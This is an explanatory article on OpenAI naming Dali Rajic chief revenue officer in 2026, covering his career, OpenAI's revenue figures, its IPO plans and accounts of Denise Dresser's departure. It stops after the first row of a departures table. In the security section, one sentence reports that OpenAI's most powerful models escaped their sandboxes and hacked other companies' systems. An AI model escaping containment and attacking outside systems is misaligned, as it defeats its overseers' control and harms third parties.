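# OpenAI's appointment of Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer

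## What OpenAI announced, and the post Rajic took over

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, named Dali Rajic as its chief revenue officer, the executive responsible for sales, on 13 August 2026. Rajic was previously president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cloud security company that Google had bought in March. He replaced Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of the workplace messaging company Slack, whom OpenAI had appointed eight months earlier. At the time, OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a public stock market, and competing for business customers with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

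OpenAI (2026) put Rajic in charge of its "global revenue organization" and asked him to build a "revenue operating system", which it did not define. The closest explanation came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, who wrote that Rajic would "turn what we've learned into repeatable execution". Presumably he meant that sales staff should use a common method to win and serve customers. OpenAI also announced a partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners, a firm that recruits sales leaders. Rajic started work on 24 August, according to *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* (Forlini, 2026).

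OpenAI credited Dresser with building the sales team, strengthening relationships with major customers and laying the "commercial foundation" of the business. She would leave "to pursue other opportunities" after a transition period. OpenAI gave no reason for the change.

OpenAI also announced that more than one billion people used its products each week, and that more than two million businesses did, "twice as many as a year ago". When it appointed Dresser in December, OpenAI (2025) had counted more than one million business customers. Both business counts are round minimums, so they are consistent with a wide range of growth rates, and OpenAI did not explain what a business has to buy to be counted. Around the end of June, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had stalled at about 900 million users. The August figure covers OpenAI's "products", so some of the increase may come from counting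 more than ChatGPT. Neither the user count nor the business count measures revenue, and many of the billion users have a free version.

### What a chief revenue officer does

In most software companies, the chief revenue officer runs the salespeople, the engineers who demonstrate the product to prospective buyers, and the "customer success" staff. Customer success staff get customers using what they have bought, so that they renew the contract and buy more. "Go-to-market" is a broader term for everything a company does to reach, win and keep customers, including pricing and dealings with partners who resell the product.

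OpenAI defined Dresser's job as revenue strategy "across enterprise and customer success", which meant selling to organisations and keeping them as customers. That description did not cover people paying for ChatGPT at home. OpenAI described Rajic's job more loosely, but it cited his experience selling to large enterprises and technical customers, which suggests that his work will be the same.

Dresser oversaw a commercial organisation of roughly 1,200 people, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* Below her, the vice president for the Americas had divided customers into industry groups such as telecommunications, retail and manufacturing. Dresser travelled constantly to meet prospective clients, "almost like the most senior salesperson", as one of Forlini's sources put it. OpenAI told Forlini that Rajic would also travel often.

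The job changed while Dresser held it. She joined under Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, according to TechRadar's *Open AI poaches Slack CEO as its chief revenue officer*. OpenAI later moved Lightcap out of that role, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, went on medical leave. Dresser had to fill in for both, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*. Simo left in July, and Brockman took over the revenue organisation early that month. Brockman decided to hire Rajic, a source told Forlini. OpenAI mentioned none of Dresser's extra duties in its announcement, so Rajic may well have a narrower job than she had by the summer.

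### How OpenAI earns money

In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the company's sources of income in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She explained that OpenAI began with subscriptions for individuals, who pay a regular fee for more capable versions of ChatGPT. It then added workplace subscriptions, which organisations buy for their employees, and attached usage-based pricing to them, so the bill rises with how much the staff use AI.

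Developers and companies can also pay for direct access to OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API). The customer's own software sends a request to a model and receives the answer, so employees don't need to open ChatGPT. A retailer might build a customer service assistant this way. OpenAI charges by the amount of processing used.

The newest income comes from advertising and shopping in the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026.

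A chief revenue officer responsible for enterprise sales mainly sells workplace subscriptions and the API. Usage-based pricing makes revenue from both less predictable than revenue from an ordinary software contract. A company that buys a thousand fixed-price licences owes the same sum whether or not anyone logs in, but a company that pays for usage can sign a contract and then spend very little or a great deal. API spending grows with use, although Friar wrote that it grows in proportion to "outcomes delivered". A customer can use a model heavily without getting much out of it.

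The day after the announcement about Rajic, Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. Consumers had accounted for 60% of the two combined at the start of 2026, and Friar had earlier expected the two to draw level only at the end of the year. The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported her remarks, citing a person at the meeting. Enterprise here means all business revenue, though it is unclear from the report whether OpenAI includes individual developers who pay for the API. Advertising was still small, approaching $1 billion a year out of a total of about $40 billion.

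Those last two figures are annualized revenue, also called the run rate, which You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, define as recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The simplest method is to take one month and multiply by twelve. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken in $2 billion a month earlier in the year:

$2 billion × 12 = $24 billion annualized

OpenAI had not earned $24 billion. It would earn that much if twelve months in a row matched the one in the sum.

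When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is far higher than the revenue it has collected. The Decoder put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, while Friar gave an annualized figure of more than $20 billion for the same year. Both can be right, since the higher figure presumably reflects the last weeks of the year, when sales were at their peak. The run rate also depends on which month is used. Friar told shareholders that revenue rose 20% in July alone, so if the $40 billion is based on July, the equivalent figure for June would have been about $33 billion.

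Sources differ on the growth rate. The Next Web put the August run rate at roughly double the level of a year before, while You and Bye say it tripled, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. Tripling is more likely to be correct, because Goldman (2025), in *For OpenAI’s chief revenue officer, research chops rather than ‘big marketing efforts’*, cited a run rate of $12 billion in September 2025, close to You and Bye's starting point. Doubling fits better if growth is measured from the end of 2025.

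According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic record sales made through cloud providers differently. OpenAI books only the share it receives (net revenue), while Anthropic books the customer's whole payment (gross revenue), so identical sales would make Anthropic look larger.

### Who ran sales before Rajic

OpenAI has given much the same work to people with different titles, so it is unclear how many revenue chiefs it has had. Lightcap was the first to be responsible for its commercial work. When OpenAI made him chief operating officer in 2022, it asked him to sharpen its "business and commercial strategies", among other duties.

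By 2024 OpenAI had a head of sales, Giancarlo Lionetti, whose title was chief commercial officer. The Information called him OpenAI's sales chief in an undated interview, which mentions a revenue target of nearly $4 billion for the year and so suggests a 2024 date. The vast majority of sales then came from individuals paying for ChatGPT. Earlier business customers had mostly been startups and software firms, but Lionetti described new contracts with healthcare, manufacturing and legal companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna. The Org's directory entry *Giancarlo Lionetti* lists the same title and an earlier job as chief revenue officer at Zapier.

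Ashley Kramer joined OpenAI in May 2025. Goldman called her OpenAI's chief revenue officer in Fortune that September. A speaker biography on an events page of the internet company Cloudflare gave her the same title and described her as in charge of "global go-to-market efforts". She had previously led revenue, strategy and marketing at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers. It is unclear whether she took over Lionetti's work or ran sales alongside him.

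OpenAI then announced Dresser's appointment on 9 December 2025. Fortune ran an Associated Press story under the headline *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025), and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Poaches Slack CEO for Revenue Chief Role* (2025) called Dresser the "first-ever" revenue chief. Fortune had thus published two incompatible descriptions of the post within three months. OpenAI did not describe Dresser as the first in its own announcement. One possible explanation is that Kramer held the title at a lower rank and OpenAI made it a top executive post for Dresser, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

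*OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) calls Rajic the "second new chief revenue officer in less than a year". This is accurate as a count of appointments, since OpenAI appointed Dresser in December and Rajic in August, but it does not mean that Rajic is the second person ever to hold the title. If Kramer counts, Rajic is at least the third, and three people held the title between September 2025 and August 2026, a faster turnover than the phrase suggests.

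Dresser's eight months are also counted from her appointment. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026) wrote on 8 April that she had just finished her first 90 days. Taken literally, that means she started in early January, although TechRadar had given December as her start. She may have been in the job for only about seven months when OpenAI named her successor.

### Where the planned listing stood

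OpenAI disclosed its first formal step towards an IPO on 8 June 2026. A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The S-1 sets out the company's finances and business risks. The SEC also accepts confidential drafts, and its staff review the finances before investors can see them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026). The company publishes the document later if it goes ahead.

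A confidential filing therefore commits a company to very little. OpenAI wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", since some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. It said it disclosed the filing only because it expected the news to leak. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) described the filing as giving OpenAI the option to list.

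Later that month Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to go public. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had reportedly rejected an earlier IPO at a lower price and was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*. That was roughly 17% more than OpenAI's valuation at the time, about $852 billion. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, fell more than 12% on the news.

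The listing date was still open when Rajic arrived. At the August shareholder meeting executives declined to discuss it, citing the confidential filing, and Forlini described a 2027 listing as likely. The delay gives Rajic time for several more quarters of sales before OpenAI has to publish its accounts.

### How people have read the change

OpenAI presents the appointment as preparation for a larger business, with Rajic expanding on the foundation Dresser built. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) largely supports that reading. It describes the recent departures as strategic more than as a sign of constant turnover, and reports that Brockman wants a leadership team that can help OpenAI overtake Anthropic among business customers.

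Others think OpenAI was dissatisfied with Dresser. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s new revenue chief has a simple mission*, wrote that Forlini's sources suggest OpenAI decided to let her go. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* drew a similar conclusion from the hiring of recruiters, reasoning that a company happy with its sales organisation would not bring in outsiders to rebuild it. It also counted Dresser as the tenth senior departure since April, which supports another view, that OpenAI has trouble keeping its leaders and Rajic could also be gone in a year or so.

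These readings can overlap, since a company may both plan for growth and be unhappy with its sales chief, but they lead to different expectations. If Dresser's results were the problem, OpenAI should have been trailing Anthropic by a margin that better selling could close. If OpenAI is right about Rajic, his methods must work for a product that customers pay for by use, and the effect must eventually appear in revenue.

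## The case for hiring Rajic

Supporters of the appointment think OpenAI already had strong products and plenty of demand, and needed someone to turn that demand into large, dependable contracts. In the announcement, Rajic similarly described OpenAI as having "enormous market pull" and promised to "build on the momentum already in place". OpenAI praised his experience running "disciplined, metrics-led revenue organizations", gained over the previous 14 years at AppDynamics, Zscaler and Wiz.

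### What Brockman wanted

Brockman had only recently turned to the commercial side of OpenAI. In July he told reporters that he had spent the previous year "very focused" on computing capacity and models and was now turning to the "compute-powered economy", Axios reported. He repeated the phrase when announcing Rajic's appointment and added that AI was "becoming embedded in every workflow". If he is right, OpenAI will have to sell to many departments that have never bought AI before. Deccan Chronicle reported that Rajic was one of the first senior executives Brockman appointed after taking responsibility for more of the company.

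Brockman wrote that the way OpenAI deploys its technology "is changing rapidly", which helps to explain why he wanted "repeatable execution". One team might spend months helping a bank use AI in its call centre, and learn which tasks suit the models, whose approval the bank needs and what the work costs. The team serving the next bank would have to start again unless someone recorded those lessons and trained other teams in them. The "revenue operating system" would presumably prevent that.

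OpenAI also said its next phase depended on proving that every dollar spent on AI had a measurable effect on the customer's business, according to IT之家's *OpenAI首席营收官丹尼斯离职，系本周第二位出走核心高管* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Usage-based pricing makes this urgent, because customers who see no benefit can often cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. Brockman said Rajic was good at building organisations that focus on customers and metrics.

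Those are separate skills, though. Rajic is well known for measuring sales staff, for example by counting their first meetings. Measuring whether AI has saved a customer money is harder, since much of the data belongs to the customer. Rajic's title at AppDynamics was chief customer and revenue officer, which suggests that he was also responsible for what happened after a sale, but OpenAI gave no example of that work in its announcement.

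### The introduction and the endorsements

Josh Kushner, an investor in OpenAI, introduced Rajic to the company, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. Brockman, who chose Rajic, had run the revenue organisation for only about six weeks when OpenAI announced the appointment. It is unclear whether Brockman considered anyone else.

The best-known endorsement came from Jyoti Bansal, the AppDynamics co-founder who hired Rajic in 2012 to lead its sales. "If OpenAI is behind on enterprise, he is definitely the guy," Bansal told Forlini. Bansal saw Rajic's work firsthand, which makes him a better judge than most, but Rajic's success at AppDynamics was also partly Bansal's, which gives him an interest in praising it. He endorsed Rajic on the condition that OpenAI was behind on enterprise, and did not say whether it was.

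A source with ties to Anthropic told Forlini that recruiting Rajic was a "coup" for OpenAI. Someone close to a competitor has less reason to flatter OpenAI, so the remark is useful evidence of Rajic's standing among people who sell to large companies, though weaker evidence of how he will do at OpenAI.

### AppDynamics, Zscaler and Wiz

Rajic, 53, has worked in information technology for more than 30 years. His earlier employers included Dell-EMC, Verint and BMC Software, according to CRN's *OpenAI Hires Google’s Wiz President As New CRO To ‘Scale’ AI Models*. At BMC in the early 2010s he worked with John McMahon, a sales executive whose methods he still follows.

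AppDynamics sold software that monitors a company's applications and helps engineers find out why, for example, a shopping site has slowed down. Rajic joined to lead sales and rose to chief revenue officer. When the company prepared for an IPO, he was a key member of the team that pitched it to investors. Investors want to know where future sales will come from and how reliable the forecasts are, and a sales chief is well placed to explain both.

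Cisco, the networking equipment company, bought AppDynamics for $3.7 billion in 2017, a day before AppDynamics shares were due to go on sale. The deal required Rajic to stay for two years. So he has prepared a company for an IPO, which is part of what OpenAI needs, but AppDynamics never had to meet his forecasts as an independent listed company.

In 2019 Rajic moved to Zscaler, which sells cloud-based security to businesses. Forlini gives Rajic's first title there as president of go-to-market and chief revenue officer, while CRN lists him as president and chief operating officer from 2019 to 2024. He probably began in the sales post, and OpenAI and CRN probably give only the later, more senior title.

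Zscaler may be the most relevant of the three to OpenAI's plans, because it was already public when Rajic arrived. A public company reports its revenue every quarter, and its share price can fall sharply if sales miss investors' expectations. Rajic worked under that pressure for about five years. A former colleague told Forlini that investors would want this kind of predictable revenue from OpenAI before its IPO.

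Rajic joined Wiz in 2024. Wiz looks for security weaknesses in companies' cloud systems. OpenAI called it "one of the fastest-growing cyber companies" and credited Rajic with helping to build its "operating discipline", but gave no growth figures. While Rajic was there, Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, Google's largest acquisition to date.

Rajic also worked on sales through partners at Wiz. The chief executive of a firm that sells Google Cloud services told CRN that Rajic "did a lot on the partner side of things" and had helped to start the Wiz Partner Alliance Program. The executive was still considering joining the programme, so the praise may rest more on reputation than on experience. Rajic's work with partners is still useful to OpenAI, which launched its own Partner Network in 2026. Rajic does not have to build that network from nothing, because OpenAI had already hired two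 people from Google Cloud to work on it. Colleen Kapase was instrumental in the launch, and Philip Larson now leads the network.

Rajic does not have a history of changing jobs every year, though one of Forlini's sources wondered whether he would still be at OpenAI in 12 or 18 months. He spent about seven years at AppDynamics, including the two that Cisco required, and about five at Zscaler. Only his stay at Wiz was short, and he left within months of its sale to Google. His past jobs don't tell us how long he will stay at OpenAI.

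### How OpenAI compares in size

OpenAI is far larger than any company whose sales Rajic has run. The sale prices of AppDynamics and Wiz give a rough idea of the gap when set against OpenAI's valuation of about $852 billion:

$852 billion ÷ $32 billion ≈ 27 times Wiz

$852 billion ÷ $3.7 billion ≈ 230 times AppDynamics

Valuations depend on what buyers expect, and the AppDynamics price is nine years old, so these ratios exaggerate or understate the difference in the size of the businesses. OpenAI's sales are a firmer point of comparison. Its annualized revenue in August was about $40 billion, more than Google paid for Wiz. It may have risen by nearly $7 billion in July alone, almost twice the price of AppDynamics.

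OpenAI's customers also differ from those of AppDynamics, Zscaler and Wiz, which all sold to organisations, usually through people who run or protect computer systems. OpenAI sells to organisations as well, but its two million businesses must include many small ones that signed up online without dealing with a salesperson. It also has hundreds of millions of individual users, and Rajic's record shows no experience of selling to consumers.

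His supporters can reply that he doesn't need that experience. OpenAI hired him to run sales, and salespeople spend most of their time on large customers. Axios reported that annualized revenue from businesses rose 32% in July, "driven largely by big enterprises". Rajic's background therefore fits an important and fast-growing part of the business, even if it doesn't cover all of it.

The size of the staff is also less daunting than the revenue. OpenAI's commercial organisation had roughly 1,200 people under Dresser, which is not unusual for a large software company. As a former chief operating officer of Zscaler, Rajic should know how to hire, train and pay a sales force of that kind.

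### Security experience and Daybreak

Rajic's years in security are useful to OpenAI partly because it wants to sell more security services. Through its main security programme, Daybreak, it pitches businesses on using its models to prevent hacks and data breaches. OpenAI expanded Daybreak into several tiers of access on 10 August, three days before it announced Rajic's appointment. The tiers may be a way to control who gets the most powerful tools, since models that help defenders find weaknesses can also help attackers.

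Forlini reported that OpenAI hoped to increase its security revenue significantly, but did not give the current figure. Security was a major focus for the Americas sales team before Rajic arrived. He adds knowledge of how heads of security at large companies choose products and what evidence they ask for. Some of them may already have bought from Zscaler or Wiz. He may also have to compete with his former employers for the same budgets.

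Brockman also said Rajic's experience was more important because companies were deciding how to adopt models with stronger hacking abilities while protecting themselves against the risks, according to IT之家. The argument applies even to customers with no interest in Daybreak. A company's security staff often have to approve new software before anyone else can use it, so a seller who can't answer their questions may lose the deal.

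Customers had good reason to ask OpenAI about security. In the week of the appointment, Axios reported that OpenAI's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other companies' systems. A sales chief with a security background can explain such incidents to worried customers and tell OpenAI what assurances they will want. He cannot make the models safer, which is a job for researchers and engineers.

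Rajic appears to have about seven years' experience selling security software, which is a substantial background for someone selling Daybreak. The Next Web's *OpenAI loses a second sales leader in a week to Salesforce* says he has "spent a decade selling security software", but he only joined Zscaler in 2019, and AppDynamics, where he worked before that, sold monitoring software.

### The team he is building

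Rajic made his first major hire within a month of starting. On 17 September Forlini reported that Brian McCarthy would become vice president of worldwide sales, a new position. McCarthy had run global revenue at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, and then at SpaceX, which he joined when it bought Cursor in August. Before that, he led enterprise sales teams at Rubrik, ThoughtSpot, AppDynamics and Qlik.

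McCarthy reported to Rajic at AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018, as vice president of sales. At OpenAI the two will build up the sales team and try to grow faster among enterprises, including those overseas. McCarthy also fills a gap in Rajic's experience. None of Rajic's three previous companies sold AI models as its main product, whereas McCarthy has recently sold an AI tool to software developers, who are among OpenAI's most important customers.

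Rajic has also recruited two sales executives from Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, a source told Forlini. Mark Fleming was Snowflake's senior vice president of enterprise sales. Jaime Patel ran enterprise sales engineering in North America, managing the technical staff who show customers what a product can do. Neither had responded to Forlini, and she did not report what posts they would hold at OpenAI. Snowflake charges customers largely by how much they use, so both should be familiar with revenue that depends on what customers do after they sign a contract.

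These appointments change the professional background of the sales leadership. Dresser came from Salesforce, as did Kaylin Voss, the head of sales in the Americas, who resigned in August to return there. Rajic is bringing in people from AppDynamics and Snowflake. In August, according to The Next Web, OpenAI had not said who would replace Voss or whether it would keep her system of dividing customers by industry. McCarthy's post is new, so his appointment does not answer either question.

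OpenAI's partnership with Chad Peets and RPT Partners should help it hire more people. RPT also helps company founders and boards plan and run their sales and marketing, according to its website, as quoted by The Stack. That work complements recruiting, because a company building a new sales team usually needs advice on which jobs to create as well as candidates to fill them. OpenAI did not say how many people RPT would help it hire, or what it would pay.

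Peets has long recruited sales leaders. He ran his own firm, Peets & Associates, from 2001 to 2018, according to The Org's *Chad Peets*. He then spent five years as a managing director at Sutter Hill Ventures, an investment firm, where he was responsible for building sales teams at the companies it backed. 20VC's *Chad Peets, Managing Partner @ RPT* (2024), a podcast page, lists him among Snowflake's early investors. More recently he has helped build sales teams at AI companies, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Factory, according to the caption to another 20VC interview (2026).

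Peets also has ties to the companies Rajic's team comes from. He was an early investor in AppDynamics, according to The Org, and he used to advise Snowflake's chief executive, according to 20VC (2026). He may therefore have helped recruit from Snowflake, although Forlini credits Rajic with those hires.

Such connections make it quicker to assemble a team. People who have worked together already know each other's habits, and a candidate is more likely to leave a good job for a boss they trust. But former colleagues may also share blind spots. People who learned to sell at AppDynamics may be slow to notice if a method that worked there fails at OpenAI.

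The same connections make the endorsements less independent than they look. Bansal, McCarthy and Peets have each had a professional or financial interest in AppDynamics's success. Their praise is still informative, since McCarthy was willing to work for Rajic again, but it should count for less than the same praise from people who had never met one another.

### How much of the growth was his doing

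The main weakness in the case is that Rajic worked for companies whose products were already in demand. A sales chief at such a company can look very good without making much difference. The product may have been better than the alternatives, or customers moving to the cloud may have needed new security tools anyway. Measuring what Rajic added at Wiz would require knowing how much it would have sold under someone else. The $32 billion price doesn't isolate his contribution, because Google was paying for the technology and the staff as well as the sales force.

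Successful sales executives also get many offers and can choose companies that are about to grow. Rajic's three good results in a row may therefore reflect skill at choosing employers, which wouldn't help OpenAI, rather than skill at selling.

His supporters reasonably reply that demand does not turn into large contracts by itself. Someone has to find the person who controls the budget, agree terms with the lawyers and persuade the security team, then make sure the customer uses the product. Rajic did this at three companies selling different products, and Bansal, who watched him do it at one of them, thinks he would be the right choice again. Luck or a good choice of employer could explain one success more easily than three.

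By OpenAI's own figures, enterprise revenue was running at roughly $20 billion a year in August, about half of the total. That is nearly $17 million for each of its 1,200 commercial staff, far more than an ordinary software company would expect a salesperson to bring in. Many customers must therefore be buying, or increasing their use, with little help from a salesperson. A sceptic would conclude that Rajic can't change much, but a supporter would say that OpenAI has hardly begun to sell properly and that a better-organised sales force could win contracts it is now missing.

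The supporter's argument is plausible, but it depends on why potential customers have not bought. Better selling can help if they have not heard from OpenAI or do not know how to start. If they prefer a competitor's model or find OpenAI's too expensive, Rajic can report the problem, but other people will have to fix it.

Success at smaller companies also doesn't guarantee that the same approach will work at OpenAI. Peets told McMahon and John Kaplan on the podcast Revenue Builders that a sales leader brings the fundamentals of a playbook to each new company, but has to "tweak and make changes to that playbook" for the company and its market. He was not talking about Rajic, but Rajic's supporters could say the same of him. Rajic has already moved from monitoring software to security, and from a private company to a listed one. Selling AI by the amount consumed is a bigger change than either,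 and his past results can't show how much of the playbook he will have to rewrite.

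## Why Dresser was replaced: three accounts

Rajic's record may explain why OpenAI wanted him, but accounts differ on why Dresser left. Dresser says she chose to leave, unnamed sources suggest that OpenAI pushed her out, and others see her exit as a sign of wider instability.

### What OpenAI and Dresser said publicly

Dresser wrote on LinkedIn that she had made "the difficult decision to leave OpenAI in the coming weeks", Axios reported. She was arranging the handover with Brockman, according to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), a Chinese article based largely on Bloomberg's reporting. Brockman wrote that she had "worked tirelessly". Dresser and OpenAI both cited "other opportunities" without naming any. All of these statements are on the record. The Next Web noted that neither side had said why she was leaving.

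OpenAI said more about why it wanted someone new. It said it was "at an inflection point" because its next models would change "how companies are built and run". A spokesperson later told Forlini that OpenAI had selected Rajic to lead the next phase of growth. OpenAI could have said all of this whether Dresser resigned or was dismissed. Companies often let departing executives present a dismissal as their own decision, so the wording is weak evidence either way.

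The timing is more informative. OpenAI announced Dresser's exit and her successor on the same day, and recruiting another company's president usually takes weeks at least. When an executive resigns without warning, a deputy usually fills in while the company searches. So either Dresser gave OpenAI plenty of notice, or OpenAI began looking while she was still running sales.

If OpenAI had long planned to replace Dresser, it kept the plan hidden. Axios reported that OpenAI had made her a figurehead at events and in the media in recent months. She was the main presenter at an event about businesses adopting AI, where she interviewed Altman on stage. *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (乐天, 2026) cites one investor who said her departure surprised OpenAI's financial backers.

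OpenAI also told the Financial Times that the recent departures were part of streamlining the organisation before the IPO, according to 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. This explanation fits less well with a voluntary exit, because a company that streamlines its management decides which executives it can do without. However, OpenAI was talking about the departures in general, and at least one of them, Simo's, followed a serious illness.

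Kevin McCormick, founder of the startup SignAudit.AI, said Dresser had probably given up a lucrative package by leaving within a year, 乐天 reported. If so, a voluntary exit is harder to explain, because she could have waited a few months and earned more. But McCormick showed no sign of knowing the terms of her contract, and she may have negotiated a settlement. OpenAI may have to disclose the terms if it publishes its S-1.

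### The claim that OpenAI let her go

Fortune published the most direct claim that OpenAI ended Dresser's employment. Garfinkle wrote that Forlini's sources suggested this, and that OpenAI wanted to take the position "in a different direction". In her own profile of Rajic, published two days earlier, Forlini wrote only that Dresser's short tenure had left many people wondering what happened. The claim rests on unnamed sources, reported second-hand by a colleague who used the cautious word "suggest".

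Axios gave a harsher account in its article on the pre-IPO departures, citing an unnamed source who said people viewed them as a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The source was describing a group that included Simo and Lightcap, and Axios did not report that the source singled out Dresser. It is also unclear who held this view. It might have been Brockman, or a few employees who were glad their bosses were leaving.

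OpenAI may have dismissed Dresser without thinking she had done badly. Garfinkle's phrase about a different direction implies only that OpenAI wanted another kind of sales chief. Axios itself wrote, in its first article on the change, that Dresser had "helped the company catch up to the competition". That is hard to reconcile with underperformance, unless OpenAI had expected her to do more than catch up.

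### Her results

On 8 April, in a strategy note marking her first 90 days, Dresser wrote that enterprise revenue had passed 40% of the total and was on track to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026. She named Goldman Sachs and State Farm as sources of new demand. She also reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had reached 3 million weekly users.

By Friar's account, enterprise customers already made up about 40% of revenue at the start of the year, so their share had barely changed in Dresser's first three months, although revenue may have grown in both parts of the business.

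Later in April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026. The company had lost ground to Google among consumers and to Anthropic in coding and enterprise sales, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait", and a spokesperson said the enterprise business was "in the best place it has ever been". The Next Web pointed out that neither remark rebuts the claim that OpenAI missed its targets.

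The shortfall worried people with influence over Dresser's future and would have put pressure on anyone in charge of sales. Quartz, citing the Journal, reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow faster, and that board members were examining the company's data centre deals more closely.

But the missed targets are weak evidence against Dresser. They covered the whole company, and most of its revenue still came from consumers. Large organisations also take months to agree a contract, so many of the sales OpenAI closed between January and March must have begun before she arrived. To blame her, one would need to know how much of the shortfall came from enterprise customers, which the reports don't include.

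### The jump in July

OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers rose 32% between June and July, while its total annualized revenue rose 20%. The figures first came out in an internal memo from Brockman. Friar later repeated them at a Goldman Sachs conference, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. They are therefore on the record, but OpenAI has not published accounts to check them against.

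IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) instead gave 20% as the growth in consumer revenue. That is probably a mistake. Friar had said that enterprise revenue now exceeded consumer revenue, so suppose the two were roughly equal in July. If June's total was 100, the figures would look like this:

June: enterprise 45.5 + consumer 54.5 = 100

July: enterprise 60 + consumer 60 = 120

Consumer revenue would then have grown by about 10%, and business customers would have supplied almost three quarters of July's growth. If consumer revenue had grown by 20%, total revenue would have risen by about 26%, well above the figure Friar gave.

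OpenAI also reached its goal of equal enterprise and consumer revenue more than four months early, so Dresser met the one target she had repeated in public. Enterprise's share rose even though consumer revenue was also growing. The Financial Times put annualized revenue at $24 billion at the end of 2025, according to 凤凰网科技. On that figure, enterprise revenue would have grown from a little under $10 billion to about $20 billion in Dresser's time. If the starting total was nearer the $20 billion that Friar gave in January, the increase was larger.

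It is harder to say how much of this growth was Dresser's doing. According to 赵, in *OpenAI年化收入提速，CFO内部喊话*, Friar and Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, credited it at a July staff meeting to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks for business users. People familiar with the figures told the Financial Times that most of this year's growth came from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released only five weeks before the newspaper's mid-August report.

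Friar also told the staff that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. If it added about $6.7 billion in July, as the August run rate implies, then its second-quarter growth averaged under 8% a month. Monthly growth then more than doubled, to 20%, in July, when OpenAI released a better model.

That slower spring could be evidence that Dresser underperformed. But if the model explains July's results, the lack of one may explain those from April to June, and Dresser would not deserve much of the blame for them. Taylor admitted at the staff meeting that OpenAI had been behind Anthropic in coding and had needed to catch up, and a sales chief can't do much about that.

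OpenAI probably didn't have July's results when it started looking for Dresser's successor. It announced Rajic's appointment on 13 August, so the search must have started in July or earlier. If results influenced the decision, they were more likely those from the first half of the year.

### How much authority she had

Dresser's job kept changing, which makes her results harder to judge. In April, OpenAI moved Lightcap to "special projects". Within about four months of her appointment, Dresser was running sales while also covering parts of Lightcap's job and parts of Simo's, who was on medical leave.

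Dresser didn't gain control of the products, though. OpenAI had asked Brockman to look after them temporarily, and on 15 May it formally put him in charge of product strategy. OpenAI still expected Simo to return then, according to a Wired report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Greg Brockman Officially Takes Control of Products at OpenAI* (2026). Dresser could tell Brockman what customers wanted, but he decided what to build.

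In early July Brockman took over the revenue organisation as well, so Dresser had held her widest responsibilities for only about three months. That is a short trial, especially for someone doing several jobs at once, although a critic could say she missed her chance, because July's growth surpassed that quarter's.

She also seems to have spent some of her time on basic improvements to the organisation. A former employee told Forlini that she worked around the clock and pushed hard for change, including reliable and detailed reporting. If OpenAI lacked such reports when she arrived, its managers would have struggled to see which teams were selling well. Rajic, whom OpenAI hired partly for his use of metrics, may benefit from any improvements she finished.

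Brockman's growing role suggests another reason for the change. Axios reported that he had been building his own team of leaders. An executive who takes over a department often wants to choose its head, even when the current one is doing reasonably well. This would explain why OpenAI replaced Dresser just as enterprise sales were accelerating. It also fits Garfinkle's report that OpenAI wanted a different direction.

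The evidence therefore favours the view that OpenAI initiated the change, but it does not rule out a resignation. Dresser may have seen that her new boss wanted someone else and decided to leave first. In that case, both her LinkedIn post and the anonymous claims would be partly right.

### Who left between April and August

At least 13 senior people, including Dresser, left OpenAI or announced they were leaving between April and August. The list below draws mainly on Axios, The Next Web and two Korean news reports, *"상장 앞두고 또 떠났다"⋯오픈AI 고위 임원 '줄퇴사', IPO 영향 촉각* (설, 2026) and *IPO 앞둔 오픈AI, 핵심 인력 잇단 이탈…데이터센터 총괄도 떠나* (정, 2026). Some dates are when a departure was announced or first reported, which is often a few weeks before the person's last day.

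| Date in 2026 | Person | Role |
|---|---|---|
| April | Kevin Weil | Vice president for science, formerly head of product |
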